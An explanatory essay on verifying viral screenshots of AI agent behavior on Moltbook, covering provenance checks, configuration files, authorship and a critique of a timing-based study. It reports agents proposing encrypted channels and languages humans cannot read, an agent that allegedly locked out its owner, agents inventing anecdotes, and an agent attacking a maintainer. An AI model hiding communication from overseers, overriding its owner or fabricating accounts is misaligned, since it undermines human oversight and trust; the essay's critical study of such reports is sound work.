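# Judging viral reports of AI agent behavior: screenshots, selection and corrections

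## How an agent's output becomes a public story

In the last days of January 2026, screenshots spread on X in which AI programs seemed to be asking one another for places to talk where humans couldn't read along. The screenshots came from Moltbook, a discussion site that had opened on 28 January and that reserves posting for software. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes a post in which a program complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and others answered by proposing a language of their own. The Blaze quoted a post proposing encrypted messages that "nobody (not the server, not even the humans)" could read. Within days, one tech site ran a headline about an AI "calling on other AIs to invent a secret language to avoid humans", and other outlets wrote that the bots were discussing private channels "spontaneously". Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria,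 former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, collected these reports and added that a researcher had traced the most viral screenshots and found that two led to people marketing messaging apps for AI and the third showed a post that did not exist.

Much of what the public hears about AI agents arrives as a picture or a quoted line, several steps removed from the machine that produced it. Some of these reports are true. Others show text that a person told the agent to write, one odd output out of thousands, or something that never happened. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the software works and how its output reaches a newspaper. It also takes some care not to dismiss a real event because the last few like it were fake.

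### Agents, operators and runs

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes by continuing whatever text it receives. An agent is such a model connected to tools (a browser, an email account, the files on a computer) so that it can take actions over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an agent can read a web page, save a note and post a comment before anyone looks at what it is doing. The operator is the person or organization that sets the agent up, writes its instructions and can intervene; on Moltbook people mostly say "owner". Operators usually keep the standing instructions in a configuration file, a text document that the software includes in the model's input.

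A run is one execution of an agent from a given starting point. A transcript is the text record of a run or conversation. It may be complete or excerpted, and anyone can trim it. The log is the software's own record, with times, tool calls and the instructions in force. Some chatbot providers issue share links, which are web addresses that show a stored conversation on the provider's own site. These are harder to doctor than a picture.

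Two runs of the same agent can produce quite different text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next, the software picks one partly at random, and the process repeats with the new fragment included. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a post has a 30% chance of opening with "Today I learned" and a 1% chance of opening with "The humans". Most runs will produce something dull, but about one in a hundred will start with the rarer opening and may become a post that people screenshot. The inputs also vary, because an agent that visits a forum at noon reads different posts than it would at four, and its stored notes grow in the meantime. Trying the same prompt once therefore can't refute a screenshot or show what the agent normally does.

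### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger that people install on their own computers. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* describes agents using it to control dozens of apps, including browsers, inboxes and smart-home controls. The program was called Clawdbot until late January 2026, then Moltbot for a few days, which explains the site's name.

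Much of the difference between one OpenClaw agent and another comes from three configuration files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, HEARTBEAT.md lists its periodic tasks, and MEMORY.md stores notes that carry over between sessions. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) concluded that agents set up this way are "closer to directed personas than independent actors". It also warns against treating them as mere mouthpieces, because once running they write continuously and react to one another, with results that no single owner controls.

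The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with his own agent and modeled it on Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called "submolts", and humans are allowed to read them. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) described how an agent joined. The owner sent it a link to a page of instructions, the agent registered an account and returned a claim link, and the owner then posted a tweet to confirm ownership. A later copy of the instructions, hosted by LM Studio, adds an email check before the tweet. These steps link an account to a person, but they don't show who wrote a particular post, because people could also post through agent accounts. To keep humans from posting, the site required a puzzle to be solved first, but *When Agents Talk* notes that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model.

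The joining instructions also included an entry for the agent's "heartbeat", its list of periodic tasks. Under this entry, an agent that had not visited the site for four hours or more was to fetch the site's current heartbeat file and follow it. The later copy of the instructions shortens the interval to 30 minutes. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the agent wakes, browses, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant until the next round. An agent could therefore post at three in the morning while its owner slept, but it visited at that hour because the site had supplied an instruction to do so and the owner had let the agent follow it.

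Moltbook's growth became part of the story, but its agent counts need to be read with care. Willison captured the home page on 30 January, when it showed 32,912 agents, and within days the site's claimed total was 1.5 million. The security company Wiz then inspected the database and found only about 17,000 human owners. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Wiz's Gal Nagli said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. Far fewer agents posted than registered. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) recorded 175,886 agents that had posted by 14 April, 28.5% of them exactly once.

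At the end of Moltbook's first week, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that an open database let anyone post as any agent on the site. By Li's account, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and returned on 3 February, having reset every agent's credentials. Gautam and colleagues found that posting peaked at 371,085 posts on 9 February and then settled at between 12,000 and 35,000 a day. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison with Reddit, found the same burst in the second week, and signs that many accounts tried the site briefly and never came back.

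On 10 March Meta said that it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* reported that existing users could carry on for now, though perhaps not permanently. The rules changed within a week. According to a summary reproduced in *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026), the main changes were that all old access keys became invalid, renewing one required human verification, and owners became solely responsible for what their agents do. Digital Today also reported the responsibility clause. The site is still running, and in June 2026 its own counter showed about 2.9 million registered agents, 206,839 of them with a verified human behind them. A screenshot from January therefore shows Moltbook under much looser rules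 than today's.

### From output to belief

Six stages lie between a model's output and a stranger's belief about AI, and a different error can enter at each.

1. Generation: a text comes into being, and the reader may credit the machine with words that a person wrote or dictated.
2. Capture: somebody picks one output and decides where to crop it, so that a rare output can pass for a normal one, or the instruction just above the crop can drop out of sight.
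3. Posting: the picture goes online with a caption, which may add a motive or a setting that the original lacks, and the picture itself may be an invention.
4. Amplification: well-known accounts share it, and their followers may take the sharer's standing as a sign that someone has checked, as when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy marveled at Moltbook while quoting screenshots that, Platformer notes, turned out to be fake.
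5. News coverage: a reporter or headline writer may turn talk about an action into the action.
6. Correction: somebody finds the mistake, possibly too late, and possibly to the notice of only a few of the people who saw the story.

Each handover also loses information. The operator has the log and the configuration files. A visitor to the site can still see the account's name and the surrounding posts. Someone scrolling through X sees only a screenshot, and a newspaper reader gets only someone else's description of it. Nearly every useful check therefore involves going back to an earlier source.

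Capture is easy to underrate because it requires no dishonesty. Of the 2.6 million posts in the archive that Gautam and colleagues assembled, 64.1% matched keyword patterns for cryptocurrency. Among the posts that drew more than 50 comments, 10a Labs found that the largest topic was how agents keep their memory from one session to the next. Neither subject makes an interesting screenshot. Before any human chose what to capture, the agents' own votes and comments had already favored posts on philosophy and identity, which drew far more engagement on average than the larger technical topics. There were also enough posts for rare types to appear regularly. The median day in March and April brought 20,421 posts, so a type that turns up once in ten thousand would still appear about twice a day.

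Kahn recalls a precedent for this in news coverage. In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Nothing rewarded the bots for sticking to English, and they drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. The Telegraph ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The shorthand was real, but the press added the frightened engineers shutting the bots down. The researchers had simply changed the settings, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people.

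### Three claims in one

A viral report about an agent usually runs three claims together:

- this text exists;
- an agent produced it without being told to;
- agents commonly do this.

A viral report may claim that a text exists, that an agent wrote it without being told to, and that agents commonly do this. The first two are existence claims, meaning that something has happened at least once, and one solid case proves them. The third is a claim about frequency, which no single case can prove, however solid, because it requires a denominator, the number of outputs, runs or situations from which the reported case came.

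"Without being told to" is the most ambiguous part of the claim. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that owners' instructions ranged from "Post about whatever you want", through naming a subject, to supplying text for the agent to post word for word. An agent can also be pushed toward a topic by its personality file, the site's instructions, or the posts it has just read. Kahn points out that once one bot has posted about robot consciousness, that post becomes part of the input of every bot that reads it. A bot that calls for a secret language may simply be replying to another bot's post about one.

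Training data can explain much of what such posts say, even when no one prompted agents to write them. Kahn writes that models have been trained on a lot of science fiction about scheming machines and a lot of Reddit, where people constantly ask to move to private messages. An agent could therefore produce these words without having a plan. That doesn't make the words fake, and Kahn acknowledges that for software able to act on people's computers, the difference between imitating a plot and having one "may become somewhat moot".

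Skeptics can overlook that a fake screenshot may still illustrate a true generalization. When Alexander had his own agent take part in Moltbook, its comments fell within the same range as everyone else's. He also argued that the comments came too fast and in too great a number for people to have dictated them all word for word. Platformer adds that Claude, the Anthropic model behind many of the agents, has a documented tendency to drift into talk of consciousness when it converses with copies of itself. Tracing the most viral screenshots to marketers and a missing post discredits those screenshots, but it seems quite likely that some other agents wrote much the same thing with nobody steering them.

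### The order of the checks

It saves work to start with the check that could end the inquiry soonest, which is whether the screenshot shows something real. If no original exists, there is nothing further to explain about that screenshot. If one does, the next step is to find out who wrote the words and on what instructions, and then to use the fuller transcript or the log to see what the excerpt leaves out. Only after these checks is it worth asking how often the behavior happens. If someone offers a statistic, it matters whether it was built from shared screenshots, since people share what is striking. The last two steps are to compare the news story with its source and to search for corrections, though a reader in a hurry might start with corrections, in case somebody else has already done the work. All of these checks apply to one well-documented story, about an agent that attacked a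 software maintainer.

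## Checking that the screenshot shows something real

Harlan Stewart traced the three most viral Moltbook screenshots about secret communication, two of them to app marketers. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so he had no obvious reason to play the story down. He posted his findings on X on 31 January 2026, while the screenshots were still spreading. The forum essay *Controversy surrounding Moltbook* reproduces his post.

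One of the two posts with a marketer behind it called for encrypted messaging. It was written by an agent named eudaemon_0, whose owner had made ClaudeConnect, an app that lets agents exchange encrypted messages. *Controversy surrounding Moltbook* objects that this hardly makes the post fake, because the app was real and the agent mentioned its tie to the app's creator in the post. If so, anyone who read the full original post would have learned about the commercial connection.

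The same account replied to Andrej Karpathy, who had shared the post with his large following. In the reply, which *Welcome to Moltbook* reprints, the agent wrote that the encryption was meant to keep third parties out and that its owner could read everything it sent. That fits poorly with the original post, which proposed a channel that not even the humans could read unless the agents chose to share. The original is the better guide to what the account proposed.

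The other marketer's agent had suggested that agents create their own language. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) quotes Stewart's description of the agent's owner as "a guy who is marketing an AI-to-AI messaging app". An owner with a product to sell has a motive to dictate a post, but that doesn't show that he did.

Stewart wrote that the third post "doesn't exist", but he had shown only that he couldn't find it. A search on 31 January would fail to find the post whether someone had made it up or had deleted it the day before. Brown wrote more cautiously that the post "may have never existed", but Kahn dropped that doubt a day later.

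Stewart told Field (2026), in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that humans seemed to have written some of the viral posts, or at least directed them. He also said that scheming by AI systems is a real concern, and that Moltbook is "just not a very clean experiment" for observing it. He investigated three screenshots, which he chose because they had spread furthest, so his findings can't be used to estimate what share of the site was genuine, and he didn't claim that they could.

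Other debunkers were less careful, and they disagreed about what was fake. Santiago Cortes's *AI Is Nothing Without Its Theatre* calls the screenshot that Karpathy reacted to "a complete fabrication". Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review, which reported that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post. According to Complex, a man named Peter Girnus claims he wrote it in 20 minutes. But eudaemon_0 had already told Karpathy that it had written the post.

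These accounts can't all be true. If a human wrote the post, the screenshot of it was not fabricated. The Blaze quotes the thread at some length and gives its title, and an account on the site publicly took responsibility for it. The post therefore very probably existed, but who wrote it is still an open question. Girnus's confession needs checking too, because admitting to a famous hoax also brings attention. Both his story and the agent's could be checked against the same log.

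### Finding the original

Stewart's kind of search requires no special tools. A reader can search for a phrase from the screenshot that is unlikely to occur anywhere else, in quotation marks, both on the site where the post supposedly appeared and on the open web. If the screenshot includes an account name, the reader can open that account's page and scroll back to the date. If it includes neither a name nor a date, the reader can follow the reshares back to the earliest copy, since whoever posted it may have cropped less and may know the original post's address.

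Once the post turns up, a checker can record its full web address, the time shown on it and the time of the visit, with the time zone. The checker can also save the page to a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which fetches the page itself and dates the copy. Other people can trust this copy more than a private screenshot because the person relying on it didn't make it. An older capture, from before the story spread, will show whether anybody has edited the post since. A missing capture means little, because web archives hold only a fraction of the pages on a busy forum. Moltbook posts may also be in researchers' bulk collections, such as the Moltbook Observatory Archive.

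The next step is to identify the account. Moltbook displayed the owner's X handle on an agent's profile, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, which is presumably how Stewart traced the agents to people selling apps. It helps to know how old the owner's account is, what else it posts and whether it links to a product.

The last step is to write to the owner, give the time of the post, and ask for the log of the run, including the agent's instructions at that time, the material it had just read and the tool call that sent the text. Some owners will refuse for good reasons, because a personal agent's log can contain private mail and passwords, so a refusal isn't evidence for or against the screenshot.

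This kind of search can also support a story that seems made up. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes an agent's Moltbook post about something that had happened "last year". The agent's software had come out only at the very end of December, so he suspected that the model had made this detail up. Other agents on the site were skeptical too. Then a commenter named Emma linked to a Reddit comment in which the agent's owner had told the story himself, eight months earlier. Alexander checked and found she was right. The Reddit comment was older than Moltbook, so nobody could have written it to support a Moltbook stunt.

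### What each kind of evidence can rule out

The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest. The order is rough because a share link and a public post are evidence of somewhat different things.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Almost nothing by itself, though it supplies words, names and dates to search for | Invention, editing, cropping, authorship |
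| Screen recording | A crude edit to a single image | A page that someone altered before recording, a staged account, everything before the recording starts |
| Share link, opened on the provider's own site | Changes to the wording by the person who shared it | Standing instructions, stored memory, discarded attempts |
| Platform record: the live post, or an archived copy that a third party made | Invention of the post by whoever shared the picture | Whether a person or a model wrote it, and any edits made before the earliest copy |
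| Complete log with the configuration files | Hidden instructions and hand-typed text, provided the log is authentic | Tampering by whoever keeps the log, and how often the behavior happens |

Screenshots rank lowest because faking one takes no special skill. Every major desktop browser includes developer tools that let a user retype any text on a page. The change appears only on that user's screen, but a screenshot of it has the right fonts, colors and buttons because the rest of the page is real. A recording of the altered page looks just as convincing. Reloading the page restores the original text, so a recording is stronger evidence if it shows a reload and the address bar, although a determined forger could build a copy of the whole site.

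Share links are much better evidence than screenshots. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience study of AI misbehavior that people report on X, write that such links "cannot be doctored or faked". That is nearly right for the wording of the conversation, because the reader's browser fetches the text from the provider. A forger would have to break into the provider's systems or lure readers to a look-alike address. But readers are still relying on the provider's security. Moltbook's pages also came from the site's own server, and for a few days outsiders could rewrite them. The big chatbot companies presumably guard their servers better than that.

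A more practical problem is that a genuine share link can leave out important context. Many chatbots let a user save standing instructions, for example to answer every question as a machine that resents its owner. Many also store notes from earlier conversations. The software adds both to the model's input, but the shared page may not show them. A user can also regenerate a reply twenty times and share only the most alarming one. So a share link can prove that the model produced these words in reply to the visible messages, but not what else was in the input or how many tries it took.

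Agent activity often has no share link. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected screenshots as well as links partly because much of what agents do happens outside chatbot conversations, for instance in a text window on a programmer's computer. The strongest evidence about an agent is therefore usually its log. But OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, so the owner could edit the log. The log is more convincing when it matches records the owner doesn't control, such as the time stamp on the public post or the model provider's record of requests.

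### Why a real Moltbook post proved little

During Moltbook's first week, finding the original post under the right account name was much weaker evidence of who posted it than on most forums, where it would nearly settle the question.

Agents post to Moltbook through its programming interface, which accepts text from other software. Each post arrives with an account's key but no information about how the text was written. Wiz found that a person could use this interface to post as an "agent" with one simple request, and that the site could not tell the difference. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who probed the site's security, told Field that the extent of human scripting was "close to impossible to measure". Slashdot's *A Security Researcher Went 'Undercover' on Moltbook* relays the account of a security professional who posed as a bot there and wrote that the agents "didn't seem to notice a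 human among them".

Until the site's open database was fixed, an intruder could also write under someone else's name, including the names of the most popular agents. O'Reilly and Wiz discovered the flaw independently, and Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that 404 Media confirmed it itself.

Outsiders could also edit existing posts. Wiz first contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and a repair at 23:29 closed off the credentials. Posts remained editable until 00:44 on 1 February, and the last repair came at 01:00. To test the flaw, Wiz replaced the title and text of one post with a notice about the test. A repair then prevented Wiz from restoring the original, and the Moltbook team deleted the post a few hours later. By the next day, a person with an honest screenshot of that post would have looked like a forger.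 This is a good reason to be cautious about the post that Stewart couldn't find.

Even the link between an agent and its owner could mislead, because Moltbook confirmed ownership by checking only that an X account had posted a tweet containing a certain code. O'Reilly wanted an account in the name of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, so he got Grok to include the code in a reply there. Moltbook then accepted him as the owner of a verified Grok account.

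The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says that an "agent" on the site could be genuine, hijacked, scripted by a human, or just a human. But the possibility of forgery is not evidence that a post was forged. Wiz documents only one altered post, which it changed itself as a test, and doesn't trace any of the viral posts to an intruder.

Skeptics also overreached, some of them with screenshots. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes an X user who posted pictures of himself directing his bot to announce a plan to overthrow humanity. He concluded that the whole site was "just humans posting through the backend". A software engineer guaranteed that people pretending to be AI had written most of the top posts. The pictures show, at most, that an owner can dictate a post, not how many owners did, and The Daily Dot rightly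 calls the engineer's claim unverifiable.

A post can also be real and written by an agent, yet describe something that never happened. Brown and *Welcome to Moltbook* both quote an owner who found that his agent had posted an anecdote about a conversation with "its human" that he had never had. He guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on the site were also untrue. That figure is only a guess, but he was unusually well placed to judge the story about himself. When an agent's post recounts an event, readers need evidence that the event happened as well as evidence that the post is real.

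### Judging a picture by how it looks

Judging a screenshot by whether it looks right works only some of the time, so it doesn't replace these checks. The fakes that Platformer lists include a supposed test for keeping humans out, which required the visitor to click a button 10,000 times in under a second. Many readers would have taken that for a joke. Another fake appeared to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details, which is harder to dismiss at a glance because agents do have access to such things.

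The posts about secret languages were even harder to verify, because real agents were writing similar posts and a forger only had to imitate them. Some people argued that the varying tone of Moltbook posts revealed human authors. Brown repeats this observation but warns that it proves nothing.

How widely a screenshot has spread may be a better clue to whether it is real than its style. *Welcome to Moltbook* argues that most of the site's content was real, but that the more viral an item was, the more likely it was to be fake in one sense or another. That seems plausible, since people who fake posts want them to be seen. But the essay gives no count to support the claim, so it is more useful for deciding which screenshots to check first than for deciding which are false.

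Software that judges plausibility has the same limits. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had far too many posts to trace each one, so they instructed a language model to mark down likely jokes, scams and promotions and to assess whether the evidence was believable. They acknowledge that some inauthentic reports may have got through. To choose the model, they compared several models' scores for 52 posts with those of two human reviewers. But the reviewers were also working from the posts and attached images. Their agreement with the model shows that both judge posts similarly, and a careful forgery could fool both. Such a filter can also reject a true report because it is strange.

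### When a report can't be confirmed or refuted

Some stories are never confirmed or disproved. One that circulated in Moltbook's first days was about an OpenClaw agent told to "Save the environment". As *Welcome to Moltbook* retells it, the agent began to spam messages about the environment and locked its owner out of the account so that he couldn't stop it. He unplugged the computer after four hours. The essay guesses that somebody engineered the episode for attention, but adds that the same thing could easily happen by accident. Public messages can show that an account sent spam, but finding out why, or whether the lockout happened, would require the owner's records.

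Such a story may still be checkable if the event would have left traces elsewhere. In another report from the same days, a Moltbook agent was suing a human in North Carolina for $100 over unpaid labor and emotional distress. When *Welcome to Moltbook* went up, bettors on a prediction market still put the chance of such a suit by the end of February at 64%, so even people with money at stake weren't sure whether it had happened. But a lawsuit creates a court file, which a reader can look for without asking the agent, its owner or Moltbook for anything.

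A failed search for the original post is stronger evidence of a fake when a genuine original would be easy to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking a screenshot is as likely to be real as fake, and that a search never turns up an original for a fake. Suppose also that a search finds 80% of genuine posts on a public forum. Out of 100 such screenshots, the search misses 10 of the 50 real ones and finds nothing for the 50 fakes. Only 10 of the 60 failed searches are for real posts, so a failed search lowers the chance that the screenshot is real from 50% to about 17%. If a search would find only 30% of genuine originals, because people often delete them, the chance falls only to about 41%. If the screenshot shows a private conversation that never had a public address, the search would fail whether the screenshot was real or fake, so the chance stays at 50%.

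Income claims are often of this last kind. Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?*, from July 2026, describes social media feeds filling with stories of people supposedly made rich by AI. It opens with one about "Mira", who draws 30 million views a week and earned $6,500 from an energy drink company for a single post. Anyone can check the view counts on a public account, and the drink company could confirm the fee. A screenshot of an earnings page is harder to check, because only the account holder and the payment company can see the original.

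Even a genuine earnings page shows only that money came in. It doesn't show what the person spent on advertising and software, whether the money came from the agent's work or from selling courses about the agent, or how many people tried the same thing and earned nothing.

Such a claim is best described as unverified, and it helps to say exactly what evidence is missing. A fair version would be: "The account's owner says that his agent earned $400,000 in a weekend. He has published a screenshot of the total, but no payment records, and no customer has confirmed a purchase." Both "An agent earned $400,000 in a weekend" and "the $400,000 story is a hoax" claim more than the evidence supports. The fair version stays accurate whether the story proves true or false, and readers can see from it which records to ask for.

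## Finding who wrote the words and on what instructions

A post that did appear on Moltbook under the named account could have originated in four ways. A person may have written it and posted it through the agent's account. A person may have told the agent what to post. The agent may have written it because its configuration file invites that sort of post, even though nobody ordered one that day. Or the agent may have written it although nothing in its instructions called for it. Viral captions nearly always imply this last origin, which is the hardest to establish.

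| Origin | What the log and the files would show | What an outsider may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by a person | The site received the post, but the agent's log has no matching output from the model | Usually nothing, since Moltbook couldn't tell a person's request from an agent's |
| Dictated to the agent | A message from the owner, shortly before the post, with the wording or the topic | Posts that follow the owner's own interests, such as a product launch |
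| Invited by a configuration file | No message from the owner, but a standing instruction about the topic, the attitude or the character to play | The same theme or manner in post after post, at all hours |
| Not invited | Nothing on the topic in the owner's messages, the standing files or the site's instructions | Similar posts from many agents whose owners have nothing in common |

The rows overlap, since an owner may name only the topic, and an agent on a forum has always just read other posts. To show that nobody invited a post, a checker needs everything that went into the model. If an owner publishes the SOUL.md file but withholds the day's messages, those messages could still have dictated the post.

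A checker can't assume that the owner wrote everything in an agent's configuration files. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that both the agent and its user can edit OpenClaw's configuration files. Either of them might have added a hostile line in SOUL.md, and dated copies of the file would help show who did. The same question comes up with the agent that attacked a software maintainer.

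### What a configuration file can do by itself

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of them used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in SOUL.md. One had the default file, and the other four had invented characters. "Oracle", whose file told it to speak rarely but with certainty, averaged 9 words per post or comment, compared with 92 for the default agent and 261 for "Explainer". "Contrarian" used about 33 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, three times the default agent's rate. Nobody dictated Contrarian's comments, but someone who had seen only that agent might have concluded that AI agents in general are argumentative.

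The experiment had only one agent per character, so it can't show how much two agents with the same file would differ. Each session also began with an instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which probably gave the file more weight than in ordinary use. Wilson and colleagues measured length and style, not whether an agent declares itself conscious. Still, a gap between 9 and 261 words is hard to attribute to chance when each agent wrote in the manner its file specified.

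The instructions that agents received on joining Moltbook, in a file called SKILL.md, also suggested that they "start a discussion about AI/agent life" or share something they had helped their human with. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, which tried to separate human influence from agents' own activity, matched only 2.46% of posts to these suggestions. But those posts averaged 38 upvotes, against 8 for the rest. Visitors who sorted by popularity would therefore have seen agents discussing life as an agent more often than the share of such posts would suggest.

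Readers can check the site's past instructions in copies kept by the Wayback Machine. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues used 41 of these copies to identify six changes to the instructions over 40 days (*Form Without Function*, 2026). Hard limits, such as caps on posting, changed agents' behavior immediately. Agents ignored milder encouragement, such as to upvote good posts, until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist they ran on every visit. So if a viral post matches a step in that checklist, the checklist probably explains it, whereas a passing hint in another file is a weaker explanation.

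### Eudaemon_0 and its owner's app

The eudaemon_0 case shows how much an outsider can work out without the log. Scott Alexander found it reassuring that the agent's owner had built the messaging app it promoted. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), he called the episode "less a story about AI rebellion than one about excessive AI loyalty" and suggested that the owner might also have done some direct puppeteering.

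A loyal agent might promote the app because its notes are full of its work on the app, or because its SOUL.md tells it to care about the project, whereas a puppeteered agent posts what its owner tells it to. Neither explanation fits the frightening version of the story, in which the agent wants to escape human observation, because the human best placed to read its messages was the app's maker.

The account's other interests count somewhat in favor of loyalty. It campaigned against agents that upvote posts automatically. It also picked up *ikhlas*, an Islamic idea of sincerity, apparently from another agent whose owner used it for prayer reminders, and then mentioned it everywhere. It's hard to see why somebody selling a messaging app would dictate that. Alexander guesses that the app keeps messages from other agents permanently in the receiving agent's input, which would explain the fixation.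 If he is right, text from one agent worked much like a standing instruction for another, although neither owner had written it.

But a person can still dictate a single post on an account that mostly runs by itself, and the post about encrypted messaging is the one the owner had an obvious motive to dictate. The owner doesn't seem to have published what the agent was told. Despite Peter Girnus's rival claim, it seems a bit more likely, from what is public, that an agent heavily exposed to its owner's product wrote the post than that a person typed it.

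Even when an owner comments, it helps to ask which origins the statement would rule out if true. The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion on Moltbook, said it happened "while I slept" and called it "self organizing". If so, the owner didn't type or dictate the posts as events unfolded, but could still have written a SOUL.md file about prophets or given an instruction at bedtime. Alexander suspected some human help, because agents on the site were much better at founding religions than at keeping them going.

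Without logs or testimony, people tend to judge who wrote a post by how it reads. Alexander took some agents' replies to spammers as genuine because they were so bad and vague, and suspected a human was behind a more pointed one. In an earlier post he had warned that a human might have initiated any particularly interesting post. That is a sensible reason to check the interesting posts first, but if it were used as a test of authorship, anything impressive that an agent wrote would count as evidence that the agent hadn't written it.

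### Li's timing method

Li looked at when accounts posted. The method relies on the heartbeat, a check that sent agents to Moltbook every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person would prompt an agent at irregular times.

For each account, Li computed the intervals between consecutive posts, leaving out comments, which agents often write in reaction to something. Li then divided the standard deviation of the intervals (a measure of how far they typically lie from their average) by the average to get the coefficient of variation. Dividing by the average lets readers compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

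Suppose that two accounts each post six times in 20 hours. Each has five intervals, which average 4 hours.

- The regular poster's intervals are 3, 5, 4, 3 and 5 hours. They miss the average by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The squares of these misses average 0.8, and the square root of that is about 0.9 hours. Dividing by 4 gives a coefficient of about 0.22.
- The irregular poster's intervals are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. They miss the average by 3, 3, 3, 3 and 12. The squares average 36, the square root is 6 hours, and the coefficient is 1.5.

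Li scored accounts on how irregularly they posted, counting those below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. An account that posts at regular intervals would pass for an agent on its heartbeat schedule, and one that posts irregularly would count as an agent with a person behind it.

The version of the study dated 12 February 2026 covers 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Li classified only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, and labeled 15.3% of them autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% ambiguous.

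The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify, so the 54.8% is 5,387 accounts, just under a tenth of all accounts in the data. Li's abstract calls the classified accounts "active agents", and *When Agents Talk* reports the result as an estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. A reader could easily conclude that people were behind most of Moltbook, which the study doesn't show.

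### Where the viral themes came from

Li then traced six themes that had made headlines. For each one, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest matching post or comment, then looked up the timing of the account behind it. Li also compared how common the theme was before and after Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown, reasoning that themes that depended on people would fade once owners had to log their agents in again. Li classed a theme as probably human-seeded if the first account's coefficient was above 1.0 or the theme's share of content fell by more than half.

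| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
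| Secret languages | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li's summary is that no viral phenomenon came from a clearly autonomous agent. That is true of the table, but chance alone would often produce the same result. Only four of the six first accounts had posted enough to classify. If 15.3% of classifiable accounts are autonomous, four drawn at random would include no autonomous account about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

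The keyword search also may not have found the posts that mattered. Its list for consciousness included the word "existence", and its list for anti-human content included "humans are". The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought such sophisticated content was unlikely to come from an "untrained system" and was consistent with careful human composition. But these agents ran on models trained on enormous amounts of text, which can easily write a short essay linking three technical fields. The first account to use a keyword also may not have written the post that was widely shared. The search did not specifically test eudaemon_0's post or any other screenshot.

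A fall in a theme's share of posts is also ambiguous. People and agents may have moved on from the first week's jokes, and the mix of posts changed, with promotional content rising from 20% to 28% after the restart. Li attributes the 3.9-fold drop in "my human" posts to a disruption of the site's own suggestions, with no human prompting involved. If a drop that large can happen that way, the 2.5-fold fall in talk of consciousness is weak evidence that people had been prompting it.

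### What irregular timing can't show

An agent can follow a perfect schedule and still post irregularly, because it decides at each visit whether to post. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with the same probability each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts will, in the long run, be the square root of the probability that it stays silent. If it posts on half its visits, the value is about 0.71, in Li's ambiguous range. If it posts on one visit in ten, the value is 0.95, close to the human-influenced range, and a sample of only a handful of posts could easily give a value above 1.0 by chance. To stay below 0.5, the agent would have to post on more than three visits out of four.

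The shutdown makes this worse. Li mentions dropping intervals of under a second from the calculation, but not the gap left by the outage. If that gap stayed in, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for twelve days, with one break of 48 hours, would score about 1.1, and Li would have counted it as human-influenced.

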